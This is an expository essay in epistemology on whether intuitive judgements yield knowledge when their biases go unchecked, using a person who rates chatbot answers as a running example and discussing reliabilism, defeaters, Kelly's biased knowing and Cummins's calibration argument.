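# Whether intuitive judgements yield knowledge when their biases are not controlled

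## What are intuitive judgement, bias and control?

An intuitive judgement is one that comes to mind without conscious inference and whose grounds the judge cannot fully state. For example, an argument may strike someone as invalid, an act as wrong, or one piece of writing as better than another. Philosophers use such judgements as evidence for and against theories, and psychologists have spent decades recording the systematic errors in them. AI developers now collect them in bulk by asking people which of two answers from a language model is better, then use the replies to train and rank models. In each of these fields, a judge who cannot state the grounds of a judgement cannot check them for bias either, so it is unclear when the judgement amounts to knowledge, or to evidence that others can use.

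Suppose Ruth asks two chatbots how to appeal a parking fine and reads their answers side by side, on a screen that shows which company made each chatbot. She admires the first company and thinks poorly of the second. As soon as she finishes reading, the first answer seems better to her, though she has not compared the two point by point. If asked why, she would say that the first answer was clearer, which may be true.

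### What kind of state is an intuition?

Philosophers disagree about what Ruth's intuition is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sorts their views into three families. David Lewis held that intuitions are simply opinions, so Ruth's intuition is her belief that the first answer is better. A narrower version counts only beliefs that a person forms without consciously inferring them from other beliefs. But a person can find a claim intuitive without believing it, which is a problem for both versions. For example, someone who has worked out which premise of a paradox is false often still finds that premise intuitive. Similarly, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after the viewer has measured them and found them equal.

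Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are inclinations, which make a belief attractive without making the person hold it. In Ernest Sosa's version, the inclination must come merely from understanding the proposition. Both views allow for intuition without belief, but George Bealer objected that inclinations last longer than intuitions do. A person driving home in heavy traffic is still inclined to accept some axiom of set theory, but has no intuition about it at that moment.

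Bealer holds that an intuition is a distinct conscious episode in which something seems true. His example is one of de Morgan's logical laws (for instance, that "not both A and B" amounts to "either not A or not B"). At first the law often seems neither true nor false, and after a moment's thought it just seems true. Timothy Williamson replied that he finds no such episode in himself, only a conscious inclination to believe.

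The question of bias does not depend on which account of intuition is right. Admiration for a company could produce a belief, an inclination or a seeming, and in each case Ruth would be unable to trace the cause. Suppose Ruth learns that company names sway her and gives up her belief, but the first answer still seems better. Lewis would have to say that the intuition has gone, and Bealer that it persists, but it would be no clearer what entitles her to rely on the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a version of Bealer's view but notes that much of its later discussion does not need it.

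### Philosophical intuitions, trained hunches and ratings

The word "intuition" also covers judgements that have little in common except their speed. Philosophers mostly use it for judgements about general principles or imagined cases. In one famous case, a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy visitor and use her organs to save five patients. The intuition that this would be wrong counts as evidence against the theory that the right act is whichever one maximises well-being. Further argument could overturn this evidence, but no later event will reveal the correct answer.

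Gigerenzer, in *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, defines intuition narrowly, as a feeling based on long experience that appears quickly in consciousness and whose rationale is unconscious. A nurse's hunch that an infant is ill fits this definition. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's explanation that skilled intuition is recognition, much as a child recognises a dog. It develops only where the cues are regular enough to learn and the person has had the chance to learn them.

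A rating is a person's record of their verdict, made on request in a fixed format, such as a score out of ten or a choice between two answers. It may come from an intuitive judgement or a slow check. Ruth could have looked up the deadline for appeals and marked down whichever answer got it wrong. Her actual rating falls somewhere between the surgeon case and the nurse's hunch. Facts could settle parts of it, such as the deadline, but there is no agreed test for others, such as whether the tone was right for a nervous reader. Unlike the nurse, Ruth seldom finds out afterwards whether the answer she preferred was the better one, so she has had little chance to train her judgement.

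### Knowledge, justification and defeaters

On the traditional definition, a person knows something when it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. A belief is justified when evidence, grounds, or a reliable way of forming beliefs connects it strongly to the truth. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that these conditions are not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* illustrates the problem with a case from Alvin Goldman. Henry drives through a town full of papier-mâché barn fronts, happens to look at one of the few real barns, and believes that he sees a barn. His eyesight justifies his belief, but he is right by luck. So knowledge requires at least a justified true belief that is not true by luck, and philosophers still dispute what rules the luck out.

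Ruth might be in Henry's position. If she would have preferred the admired company's answer regardless of its content, and that answer happens to be better, her belief is true in much the same way as Henry's.

Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* defines a defeater as a consideration that reduces or removes the justification for a belief. Philosophers use the term for both facts and mental states. Suppose someone sees a widget that looks blue, unaware that a blue light is shining on it. Some philosophers call the fact that the light is shining a defeater because it prevents him from knowing that the widget is blue, even if it is blue and his belief is reasonable. Others reserve the term for a mental state, such as his coming to believe that the light is blue, which removes the justification he had. The company's name could be either kind of defeater for Ruth. If it sways her without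 her knowledge, that fact prevents her from knowing. Once she has evidence that it sways her, her justification is weakened too.

In epistemology, a reliable source is one whose outputs are mostly true. In psychological and educational testing, "reliability" instead means the extent to which scores are consistent across occasions of testing, editions of a test, or raters (Livingston, 2018, *Test Reliability*). Ennis (1999), in *Test Reliability*, illustrates the difference with a compass that always reads 180 degrees off. The compass is perfectly consistent, but a pilot who trusts it in cloud over Denver may fly west into a mountain while believing that he is flying east. Consistency alone therefore does not make a source reliable in the epistemological sense. Ennis thought that the technical usage misleads parents and legislators. In the same volume, *Trustworthiness and Consistency* (1999)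 objected that he had no adequate evidence that it does.

The compass lacks validity, the degree to which a rating or reading measures what it is meant to measure. Lee and Harris (2025) state in *Reliability in Educational Measurement* that bias can lower validity but does not affect consistency. This is because test theory usually defines a test taker's "true score" as the average of the scores she would get over many repetitions, and measurement error as the distance from that average. A rater who is always two points too harsh lowers the average itself, so the harshness does not count as error. If Ruth favours one company every time, her verdicts may well agree with one another more than a fair judge's would.

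### Bias, noise and the size of an error

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in a book reviewed by Public Discourse (2023), says that bias "involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a more critical review of the same book, objects that this definition is too broad. A basketball referee who makes the same mistaken call equally often against both teams departs from the rules systematically but favours nobody, so the reviewer would call him incompetent rather than biased. Kelly also distinguishes a sense of "bias" that implies criticism, as with a crooked judge, from a neutral sense, as with a weighted coin. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against positing the neutral sense.

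This report uses "bias" in the statistical sense of systematic error, a tendency to err in one direction that repetition does not remove. The referee is biased in this sense, and so is a bathroom scale that reads ten pounds low. Calling them biased does not imply blame. Psychologists also use the word for the mechanism that produces the error. Ruth's admiration for a company would be a bias in that sense, while the statistical bias would be the number of points her admiration adds to her average score.

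Noise is scatter in judgements that should agree. Kahneman, quoted in Thought Economics, compares it to measuring one line repeatedly with a very fine ruler and getting slightly different numbers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, illustrate bias with a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land together but away from the bull's-eye, so that an observer could predict where the next one will go. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that an organisation can measure noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving several employees the same case and looking at the spread of their answers. Measuring the total bias of those answers requires knowing the correct one.

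The two combine in a simple formula. Mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the ratings and the correct value, and

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically fall from their own average. Each error is the sum of a fixed part *b*, the bias, and a varying part *n* that averages zero, so the squared error is *b*² + 2*bn* + *n*². Over many ratings, 2*bn* averages out to zero and the average of *n*² is the variance, which gives the formula.

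Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 10, and Ruth, rating it afresh on many different days, gives it 5 half the time and 9 the other half. Her average is 7, so her bias is 1. Each rating is 2 away from that average, so her standard deviation is 2. The formula gives a mean squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. Her errors are −1 and +3, and their squares, 1 and 9, also average 5. If she averaged a great many of her own ratings, the scatter would shrink towards nothing, and the mean squared error of that average would fall towards 1. Whether averaging over different raters does better depends on whether they share their errors. If she removed the bias but kept the scatter, the error would fall only to 4. Noise therefore accounts for most of the error in this example, and Kahneman suspects that the same is true in many real situations.

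Bias affects choices differently from scores. If Ruth gave every answer an extra point, all her scores would be wrong, but her choice between two answers would stay the same. Giving an extra point only to the admired company's answers could change her choice. If, ignoring scatter, that company's answer deserves 6 and the rival's deserves 6.5, Ruth scores them 7 and 6.5 and picks the wrong one. If they deserve 8 and 5, she picks the right one even though she still adds the extra point.

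### Two ways to control a bias

A control is a procedure that prevents a bias from affecting the judgement, or that measures the bias so that someone can subtract it. Resolving to be fair is not a control, because people can be biased without noticing. Kahneman and Klein describe asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, before both groups estimate the average. Their estimates can differ by as much as $35,000, yet the people affected confidently deny that the first question influenced them.

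An experimenter could try to keep the bias out by removing the company names before Ruth reads the answers. This is blinding, which means hiding from a judge information that could sway the verdict but is not evidence for it. The experimenter doesn't need to know how strongly the names affect Ruth, or whether they affect her at all. But blinding works only on information that can be hidden. Ruth may recognise a company's style without its name, and if she favours long answers, blinding cannot help, because she sees how long an answer is when she reads it.

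The alternative is calibration, which means checking a source of judgements against something known independently of it and correcting it accordingly. Anyone who knows that the bathroom scale reads ten pounds low can add ten to its reading. To calibrate Ruth's scores, a researcher would have her score a reference sample, a set of answers that already have trusted scores, and compare the two sets of scores. If she gives the admired company one point too many on average, the researcher deducts a point from her later scores for that company. Calibration can correct a preference for longer answers just as easily, provided that the researcher thinks to look for it. But it requires trusted scores, and the bias has to stay the same size when Ruth moves on to new material. Deducting the average error also doesn't reduce the scatter in her scores. Trusted answers are so hard to find for philosophical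 verdicts that some philosophers think intuition cannot be calibrated.

### Three questions about one verdict

Someone who asks whether Ruth's verdict is sound could be asking whether it is in fact free of distorting bias (bias strong enough to change the verdict), whether Ruth has reason to think it is, or whether anyone else can check. People often confuse these questions, but answering one does not answer the other two.

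Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a man named Truenorth, who has a highly reliable inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. At a party, the other guests blindfold him, spin him round and ask him to point north. He does so correctly ten times, but nobody tells him the results. The guests, who kept count, have excellent reason to think his pointing is accurate, while he has none. Whether Truenorth knows which way north lies is disputed.

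Suppose instead that Ruth clearly remembers making up her mind before she noticed the company names. That gives her some reason to think the names did not sway her, but the memory may be mistaken, and nobody else can confirm it. Merely feeling that she had been fair would give her much less reason. Kahneman and Klein found no subjective marker that separates correct intuitions from those produced by a poor rule of thumb, and psychologists speak of a "bias blind spot", the tendency to see other people's biases and miss one's own.

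How much reason Ruth needs is also open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two sceptical arguments about intuition that differ on this. The first requires the judge to have independent justification for believing that the source is reliable, while the second requires only that the judge have no undefeated reason to think it unreliable. If Ruth has never thought about company names and has no other cause for doubt, she meets the second requirement but may well fail the first.

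Unlike Ruth, a developer who buys a hundred thousand ratings from strangers can't draw on her memory of how she decided, because he never hears of it. He can use her verdict as evidence only to the extent that he can check it or the procedure that produced it.

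## Can a biased or unchecked judge have knowledge?

Ruth may know that the first answer is better even if nobody else can tell that she knows. Philosophers disagree about what such knowledge requires. Some hold that if the answer seems better to her, she is justified in believing it until she gets a reason for doubt. Others require her way of judging to be reliable, whether or not anyone has checked it, and a stricter group requires her to have independent reason to trust it. Two imaginary cases are the standard tests of these views. In one, a demon deceives a careful thinker about nearly everything. In the other, a person uses a source to prove that source's own accuracy.

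### When something seems true

Michael Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism is that if something seems true to a person, she has at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater. The principle covers sight and memory as well as intuition. James Pryor defends a similar view of perception, which he calls dogmatism. On this view, a woman who seems to see her hands is justified in believing that she has hands, without first needing a reason to think that she isn't dreaming.

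Elijah Chudnoff sets a stricter condition than Huemer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with philosophers who hold that an intuition presents a proposition to a person as true. He thinks the intuition justifies her in believing the proposition when she also seems to be aware of what makes it true. For example, someone who wonders whether a square could have five sides will usually feel that she can see why it couldn't. If Ruth seems to see what makes the first answer better, such as a step that the second leaves out, her intuition may meet Chudnoff's condition. A bare sense that the first answer is better would not meet it, though it would be enough for Huemer.

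Huemer argues that critics of phenomenal conservatism have to rely on it. They reject it because some argument against it seems sound to them, and if seemings justified nothing, they would have no justification for rejecting it. This is less decisive than it looks, since critics can say that only some seemings justify. A second argument is that the demand for reasons has to stop somewhere. If Ruth needed a reason to trust her judgement, she would also need a reason to trust whatever supplied that reason.

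Bias is a problem for phenomenal conservatism because it can produce the seeming itself. Susanna Siegel's example is Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. The belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes the look as confirmation. If the look justifies her belief, then an unfounded belief has gained support from its own effect. Ruth may be in a similar circle, in which her admiration for the company makes its answer seem clearer and the clear answer then strengthens her admiration.

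Huemer accepts that someone like Jill is justified as long as she has no idea where the look comes from. This is easier to accept if we distinguish justification from knowledge. He can allow Ruth some justification for her verdict and still deny that she knows it is true.

### When the source is reliable

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs. The person does not have to know anything about the process, and nobody has to have tested it. This view, called reliabilism, explains how small children can know things by sight without being able to assess their eyesight. On this view, the neonatal nurses could also have known that an infant was ill before researchers worked out which cues the nurses were using.

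Under reliabilism, whether Ruth has knowledge depends on how often her process gives the right answer, and that rate depends on how the process is described. It could be described as comparing chatbots, as comparing chatbots with the company names visible, or, most narrowly, as comparing a chatbot from a company she admires with one from a company she thinks poorly of. She might be right 90% of the time under the first description and 55% under the last. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that reliabilists have no principled way to choose between such descriptions. When the concern is bias, there is at least a practical reason to prefer the narrow one, because a bias that affects only a few pairs of answers will hardly change an average over all of them.

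The demon case, known as the new evil demon problem, is a more direct challenge. Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen adapted it from Descartes in the 1980s. Suppose Ruth has a double who has had exactly the same experiences and reasoned in the same way, but a demon produced all the double's experiences, and nearly everything she believes about the world is false. The double's processes are unreliable, so simple reliabilism implies that her beliefs are unjustified. Yet she seems no less justified than Ruth, since she has the same apparent evidence and has handled it just as well. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes such cases to show that justification does not require reliability.

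Goldman later answered by distinguishing strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which requires only that the person be blameless in her belief. The double has weak justification. Phenomenal conservatives don't need this distinction because, on their view, both women have the same justification if things seem the same to them, as they do here.

Even if the conservatives are right about the double, her false beliefs are not knowledge, and nobody in the dispute thinks they are. The case may show that a judge with a hidden bias can have justified beliefs, but it does not support the claim that she has knowledge.

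The double also differs from Ruth in where any error comes from. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer points out that people once fitted their beliefs to the evidence and concluded that the sun goes round the earth. He would call them mistaken but not biased, and he thinks the same of people trapped in a simulated world. Their errors are biased in the statistical sense, because they all run in one direction, but they come from the evidence these people had. Ruth has both answers in front of her in full, so any error would come from how she assesses them. Someone who sympathises with the double could therefore still think that Ruth's belief is unjustified.

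### Using a source to confirm itself

Jonathan Vogel described the other test in 2000. Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge, which is reliable, although she has no evidence that it is. One morning she sees that the gauge reads "full" and believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing the same thing on many mornings, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

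Each step seems acceptable to a reliabilist. The gauge is reliable, so Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified, and so are her beliefs about what the gauge reads. Combining two justified beliefs is harmless, and generalising from many cases is ordinary induction. But she has never checked the tank by any other means, so it is hard to believe that she has learned anything about the gauge from this reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

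Ruth could do the same with a hundred of her own verdicts. Each time, she notes which answer she preferred, assumes it was the better one, and gives herself a point. She would score 100 out of 100 whether all her verdicts were correct or only 55 were, so she can't learn from the score how good a judge she is.

Cohen argued in 2002 that the difficulty affects any theory on which a person can learn from a source before she has reason to think it reliable. That includes Pryor's dogmatism and Huemer's principle. In one of his examples, someone sees a table that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then infers that it is not a white table under red lighting. That seems far too easy a way to rule out trick lighting.

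Defenders of these theories can accept Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and reject her conclusion about the gauge by arguing that a test supports a source only if the source could have failed it. By the same reasoning, Ruth could know that this answer is better without being able to use many such verdicts to show that she judges well. The reply is plausible, but if Roxanne knows each morning that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", it is awkward to say that she can't combine what she knows to reach a conclusion about the gauge.

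### Requiring an independent reason

On the stricter view, Roxanne goes wrong on the first morning. She isn't entitled to believe the gauge until she has some other reason to trust it, such as a mechanic's word or how much petrol the tank takes when she fills it. Ruth would similarly need evidence, independent of her own verdicts, that she judges chatbots well.

This view handles both tests. It prevents bootstrapping, and it can treat Ruth and her deceived double alike, provided that a person could have an independent reason even if the world were not as it appears. The double seems to remember the same successes and praise from colleagues, so she has whatever reasons Ruth has.

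The requirement rules out too much. A four-year-old knows that there is a dog in the garden but has no reason, independent of her senses, to trust them. Adults are in much the same position, because any check on perception or memory uses perception or memory at some point. Philosophers who apply the requirement to intuition face a regress, because whatever calibrates the intuition seems to need calibration too. Cohen later suggested that people have some justification for trusting their basic sources of knowledge that does not depend on a track record. This would allow the four-year-old to know about the dog, but it is hard to see how it would extend to preferences between chatbots.

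The stricter view is more reasonable when an independent check is available and the judge has not bothered to make it. Ruth, for example, could look up the rules on parking appeals, whereas nobody can check perception as a whole without relying on perception.

### Kelly's case for biased knowing

None of these views implies that a biased judge can never have knowledge. Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that she sometimes can. In his summary of the argument, *Bias, Knowledge, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (2024), he claims that a biased believer can know something even if her bias guarantees that she would have believed it had it been false.

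Suppose Ruth notices that the second answer tells readers to pay the fine before appealing, and she knows that paying would end their right to appeal. She concludes that the first answer, which gets this right, is better. Her feelings about the two companies would have led her to that conclusion anyway. But she has found a serious mistake and understood why it matters, and it would be odd to say that she doesn't know which answer is better just because she would have been unfair if there had been no mistake.

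Robert Nozick discussed a case with the same structure. A grandmother sees her grandson and believes that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her that he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she is looking at him. Nozick thought that knowledge should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. The grandmother's belief fails this condition, so he restricted it to the method she actually used. If her grandson had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed. The same restriction helps Ruth, because she would not have found that mistake in a correct answer.

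Kelly applies biased knowing to philosophical scepticism, where ordinary cases support it less. A person deceived by a demon would still believe that she was not deceived, and no method would have revealed the deception. According to Veber's summary in *Biased Knowers, Biased Reasons, and Biased Philosophers*, Kelly reads the classic sceptical argument as an attempt to show that our commonsense beliefs are biased against the sceptic. Kelly grants that they are, but replies that they can still be knowledge.

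Bias sometimes excludes knowledge, and Kelly proposes that it does so when the belief manifests the bias. A bad-tempered man who shouts to warn someone about a falling ladder is not showing his temper, though he might well have shouted anyway. Likewise, in the case of the mistake, Ruth's verdict agrees with her bias, but the mistake is what convinced her. If the company's name had convinced her, the verdict would have manifested the bias, and she would not have known even if she had been right.

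The two can be hard to separate in practice. Ruth may have found the mistake about payment because she read the disliked company's answer more suspiciously. She still knows that the answer is wrong about payment, but she may have missed a worse mistake in the answer she read kindly. If so, she doesn't know that the answer she read kindly is better overall.

Kelly also compares three people who all believe, correctly in his example, that pit bulls are dangerous. The first believes it out of bias, with no evidence. The second believes it only because of compelling evidence. The third also has no evidence, but was born with the belief because evolution favoured people who had it. (The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer suggests that readers think of snakes instead.) Kelly argues that the third person is not right by accident. The reviewer takes him to mean that a true belief counts as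 knowledge if it comes from a process that is non-accidentally reliable, perhaps with a further condition about defeaters.

The reviewer thinks this is too generous, and devised the case of Truenorth at the party to show why. Truenorth's ability could have evolved because it helped his ancestors find water, so his reliability is no accident. But from his own point of view he might as well be guessing, so the reviewer concludes that he does not know. Laurence BonJour had earlier used a similar case, about a clairvoyant with no evidence of his powers, against reliabilism generally.

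A reliabilist can disagree about Truenorth, and the disagreement has no obvious resolution. Both sides rely on how the case strikes philosophers, many of whom already have a theory to defend. Their verdicts are themselves intuitive judgements whose biases nobody has controlled. Kelly claims that biased knowing has significant implications for philosophical method. One natural implication is that a philosopher could know that Truenorth lacks knowledge even if her theory would have made her say so whether or not it was true, though this would do little to reassure an opponent who had the opposite intuition.

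### Objections from Veber and Berker

Veber objects that Kelly has answered the wrong sceptical complaint. According to Veber, the sceptic should say that our beliefs about the external world rest on reasons we know to be biased, and Kelly has not shown that this kind of bias is compatible with knowledge. A pregnancy test that always reads "negative" would be a biased reason. A woman who knew about the fault could not learn from the test that she wasn't pregnant, even if she was fair-minded about the result.

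This is a serious objection to Kelly's reply to the sceptic, because our experiences would be the same if a demon were producing them, but it is a much weaker objection to his claim about everyday bias. The bad advice about payment would not have been on Ruth's screen if the second answer had been correct, so her reason is good even though she is biased.

Veber also complains that Kelly is doing what Veber calls "unambitious epistemology". Veber had argued in an earlier paper that philosophers should try to persuade the sceptic, and he finds a reply that gives up on this unsatisfactory. In *Bias Defended* (2024), Kelly defends the more modest project. He seems entitled to it, because a person can know something without being able to convince a determined doubter. But this kind of account offers little help to anyone who has to decide whether to believe Ruth.

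Berker objects to the neutral sense of "bias" that Kelly relies on when he concedes that we are biased against sceptical hypotheses. If the word always implies criticism, Kelly has conceded that our belief in an external world is defective in some way, which makes it harder to claim as knowledge. In his reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly denies that using the word without criticism is always a misuse, and defends biased knowing against a dilemma that Berker raised. The outcome matters more for scepticism than for Ruth, because she could still recognise bad advice about a parking fine even if her admiration for the company were a fault.

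### When evidence of bias becomes a defeater

Once Ruth learns that company names sway her, she has a reason to doubt that her impression is a good guide, but no reason to think that the second answer is better. John Pollock called this an "undercutting" defeater. If a lawyer told her that the first answer gave the wrong deadline, she would have what Pollock called a "rebutting" defeater, which counts directly against her verdict.

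Evidence of bias undercuts a particular verdict only if it applies to this judge and this kind of case, and the bias is large compared with the difference she sees. If Ruth learns that her admiration adds a point, as in the earlier example, she should withdraw a preference based on scores of 7 and 6.5, but not one based on scores of 9 and 5.

More often a judge has only general evidence, such as a study in which most people favoured brands they already liked. Unless Ruth has reason to think she is an exception, the study should lower her confidence, though by less than a test of her own ratings would. Jennifer Saul has argued that research on implicit bias calls for doubt about a wide range of everyday judgements. Such doubt can't extend to every judgement, because it would then include the researchers' own and remove the grounds for the doubt. Doubt about ratings of familiar brands doesn't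 have this problem.

Disagreement can also lead to a charge of bias, as when another rater prefers the second answer and tells Ruth that she is partial. If neither can show that the other is biased, perhaps both should become less confident. Kelly holds that, other things being equal, whichever rater is in fact unbiased is in a stronger position to stand firm. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer replies that the unbiased rater is more likely to be right but no more rational, just as Truenorth is no more rational than a lucky guesser. Kelly and the reviewer disagree because they have different views of justification. Ruth would find Kelly's advice difficult to use, since she would already have to know which rater was unbiased.

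A judge can regain her justification if she replaces the grounds she has come to doubt. Ruth might look up the rules, or judge a new pair of answers with the names removed. Thinking back over the original verdict and finding nothing wrong with it helps much less.

### Why introspection is a poor check

In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) note that people with a bias blind spot often rate themselves as less susceptible to common biases than other people. Most people cannot be less biased than most others, so many of these ratings must be wrong.

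Kelly's explanation, as Public Discourse reports it, is that people use different methods to assess themselves and others. They apply what they know about how bias works to other people, but when they assess themselves, they look inward, find no sign of bias, and disregard that knowledge. The reviewer, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague asking how he could teach the subject fairly. When he asked whether she would wonder the same about a professor who supported abortion rights, she said that was different.

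Mandel and colleagues tested three rival explanations of the blind spot. One was that people rely on introspection more when they assess themselves. Another was that the people who show the blind spot most strongly really are less biased than others, in which case some of their confidence would be deserved. The third was that the effect comes from how people understand and answer experimenters' questions.

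In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2024), Kelly makes the stronger claim that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to detect one's own biases, so that even God could not have made creatures who did it well. His definition of bias suggests why, since a person can detect a departure from a standard only by comparing her judgements with what the standard requires. Ruth can learn by introspection that she admires the first company, but not whether its answers deserve the scores she gives them. If she rereads the answers to check, she relies on the same judgement that is in question, so the scores will probably seem right again.

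Introspection can still help. Ruth's discovery that she admires one of the companies is a good reason to hide the names. Kelly also accepts, in *In Defense of Bias*, that some of his claims depend on further empirical research. The main danger is treating a clear conscience as evidence of fairness. Biased and fair judges alike will usually find no bias when they examine themselves, so finding none does little to show whether a judge is fair.

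Asking other people is better, but a biased judge may choose the wrong people to ask. Kelly speculates that people with accurate views on a subject will tend to judge other people and sources accurately, and so improve further, while people with biased views will tend to trust the wrong sources and get worse. If Ruth consults only friends who share her opinion of the company, they will probably tell her she has been fair.

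### What a biased verdict is worth to someone else

The developer who buys Ruth's ratings wants to know how much her verdict should change his mind. Call the admired company's answer A and the rival's B. Suppose he has measured her habits and found that she says "A is better" with probability 0.95 when A is better and 0.85 when B is better. Before he hears her verdict, he thinks A and B are equally likely to be the better answer.

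Imagine 200 comparisons, with A better in 100 of them and B better in the other 100. Ruth says "A is better" 95 times in the first hundred and 85 times in the second, which makes 180 times altogether. She is right in 95 of those 180 cases, or about 53%. The general rule multiplies the odds he started with by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if it is true divided by its probability if it is false:

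odds after the verdict = odds before × (0.95 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 1 × 1.12.

Odds of 1.12 to 1 are a probability of about 53%, so her verdict has raised the developer's confidence that A is better by only three percentage points. If he had heard only that Ruth picks A in 95% of the cases where A is better, he might have assumed she was equally good at spotting B and become 95% confident.

Her rarer verdict, "B is better", is much more reliable, because a judge who goes against her bias usually has some reason to. She gives it in 20 of the 200 comparisons and is right in 15 of those, or 75%.

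A source can be reliable and still supply no evidence. Suppose the admired company's answer is better in 80% of comparisons. A rater who always chose that company, without reading anything, would be right 80% of the time. Ruth, with the same habits as before, would be right 79% of the time. The rater who doesn't read has the better record and would pass a simple test of reliability. But he would have given the same verdict whichever answer was better, so after hearing it the developer should still be 80% confident that the company's answer is better. Ruth's "A is better" would raise his confidence to about 82%.

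None of this conflicts with Kelly. The figures of 0.95 and 0.85 describe how often Ruth gives a verdict over many comparisons, while his claim concerns the basis of a single belief. Many habits could produce the same figures. For example, in every hundred comparisons, Ruth might choose A 85 times because of the company names, choose B 5 times through carelessness, and judge the other 10 correctly from the content of the answers. She may well know which answer is better in those 10. She may also know in some of the 85, if she noticed a decisive mistake in B as well as the name above it.

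The developer cannot pick out the verdicts that Ruth knows to be true, because he receives the same three words each time. If he has no other information, he should give every "A is better" the same small weight. Ordinarily a person can learn something just by being told it by someone who knows. But the developer knows how Ruth votes, and that gives him a defeater for her word even when she has none herself.

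He could learn more from Ruth by asking for her reason. If she writes that B includes advice to pay before appealing, he can check whether it does and whether the advice is bad. Her opinion of the company doesn't affect whether she is right about that mistake, though it may explain why she reported it and none of the mistakes in A.

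## Can intuition be calibrated like an instrument?

The developer can check Ruth's complaint about paying before an appeal because the parking rules don't depend on what anyone thinks of the two answers. A philosopher has no such rules for checking her verdict on Truenorth, or on the surgeon who kills one visitor to save five patients. Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that philosophers can never usefully check such verdicts and should therefore stop treating them as evidence.

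### Cummins's argument

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, compares how philosophers use intuitions with how scientists use observations. In "reflective equilibrium", a philosopher changes her theory to fit her intuitions, and sometimes gives up an intuition to keep a good theory, until the two agree. Similarly, scientists have to change a theory that conflicts with a reading unless they have a plausible ground for dismissing the reading as noise. Cummins thinks that reflective equilibrium owes whatever authority it has to this resemblance, so intuitions must be able to play the role that observations play in science.

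Scientists can use observations this way because they can test the source. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had created them. In Cummins's view, the right response was to point the telescope at something whose size, shape, distance and colour people already knew, and see what distortions it introduced.

To test intuition in the same way, a philosopher would need a set of correct answers to compare it with. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out four conditions that Cummins places on those answers:

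- They must concern the same subject as the intuitions, such as knowledge or moral wrongness.
- They must not come from intuition.
- They must not come from any other source that itself needs calibrating. This rules out the intuitions of experts, since nobody has calibrated those either.
- They must not be limited to cases on which everyone already agrees, because everyone would pass such a test.

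Cummins thinks only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could meet all four. A philosopher might accept such a theory because it was simple, elegant and fertile, without relying on intuitions about cases. But she could then use a complete theory of knowledge to work out whether Truenorth knows which way north lies, and she would no longer need her intuition about him. Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed", because the philosopher has no grounds for trusting hers until she has the theory.

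He also suggests that intuitions probably come from theories that people hold without realising it, and that these theories are probably inaccurate. This would account for why philosophers can always explain away each other's intuitions. Each can say that the other's verdict comes from a bad theory, and neither has a test that would show otherwise.

### The regress and the eye examination

Irikefe objects that even Galileo's telescope would have failed Cummins's test. People knew a tower's size and distance by using their eyes and measuring rods, which also need calibrating, so checking the telescope against a tower breaks the third condition. Citing Edouard Machery, Irikefe adds that the telescope had been checked against towers on earth but never against craters on the moon, so opponents such as Martin Horky could say that it might work differently when pointed at the sky.

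The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the argument's general principle that nobody is justified in trusting a source without independent reason to think it reliable. If intuition needs checking against a second source, the second needs checking against a third, and so on without end. Perhaps nobody can complete such a series, in which case the principle also rules out trusting sight and memory. But if people can have justified beliefs without completing it, the principle is false. The entry adds that anyone who argues for the principle will probably have to rely on intuitions about justification, even though the argument is meant to discredit intuition.

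Cummins's defenders could avoid the last difficulty by appealing to the history of science, in which unchecked instruments have often misled people. That would be good evidence for a policy of checking instruments when possible, but much weaker evidence that a person never has justification without a check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this principle is plausible for instruments, so the dispute depends on whether intuition is more like a telescope or more like eyesight.

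Irikefe compares intuition to eyesight. An ophthalmologist tests a patient's vision by noting which letters on a chart he reads correctly, so she has to see the chart herself. If someone has tested her eyes, that person also had to see a chart, and somewhere in the chain there is an examiner whose eyes nobody has tested. By Cummins's third condition, then, no eye examination has ever calibrated anyone's vision. Irikefe concludes that the condition is too strict, and cites Ernest Sosa among others who have made similar points.

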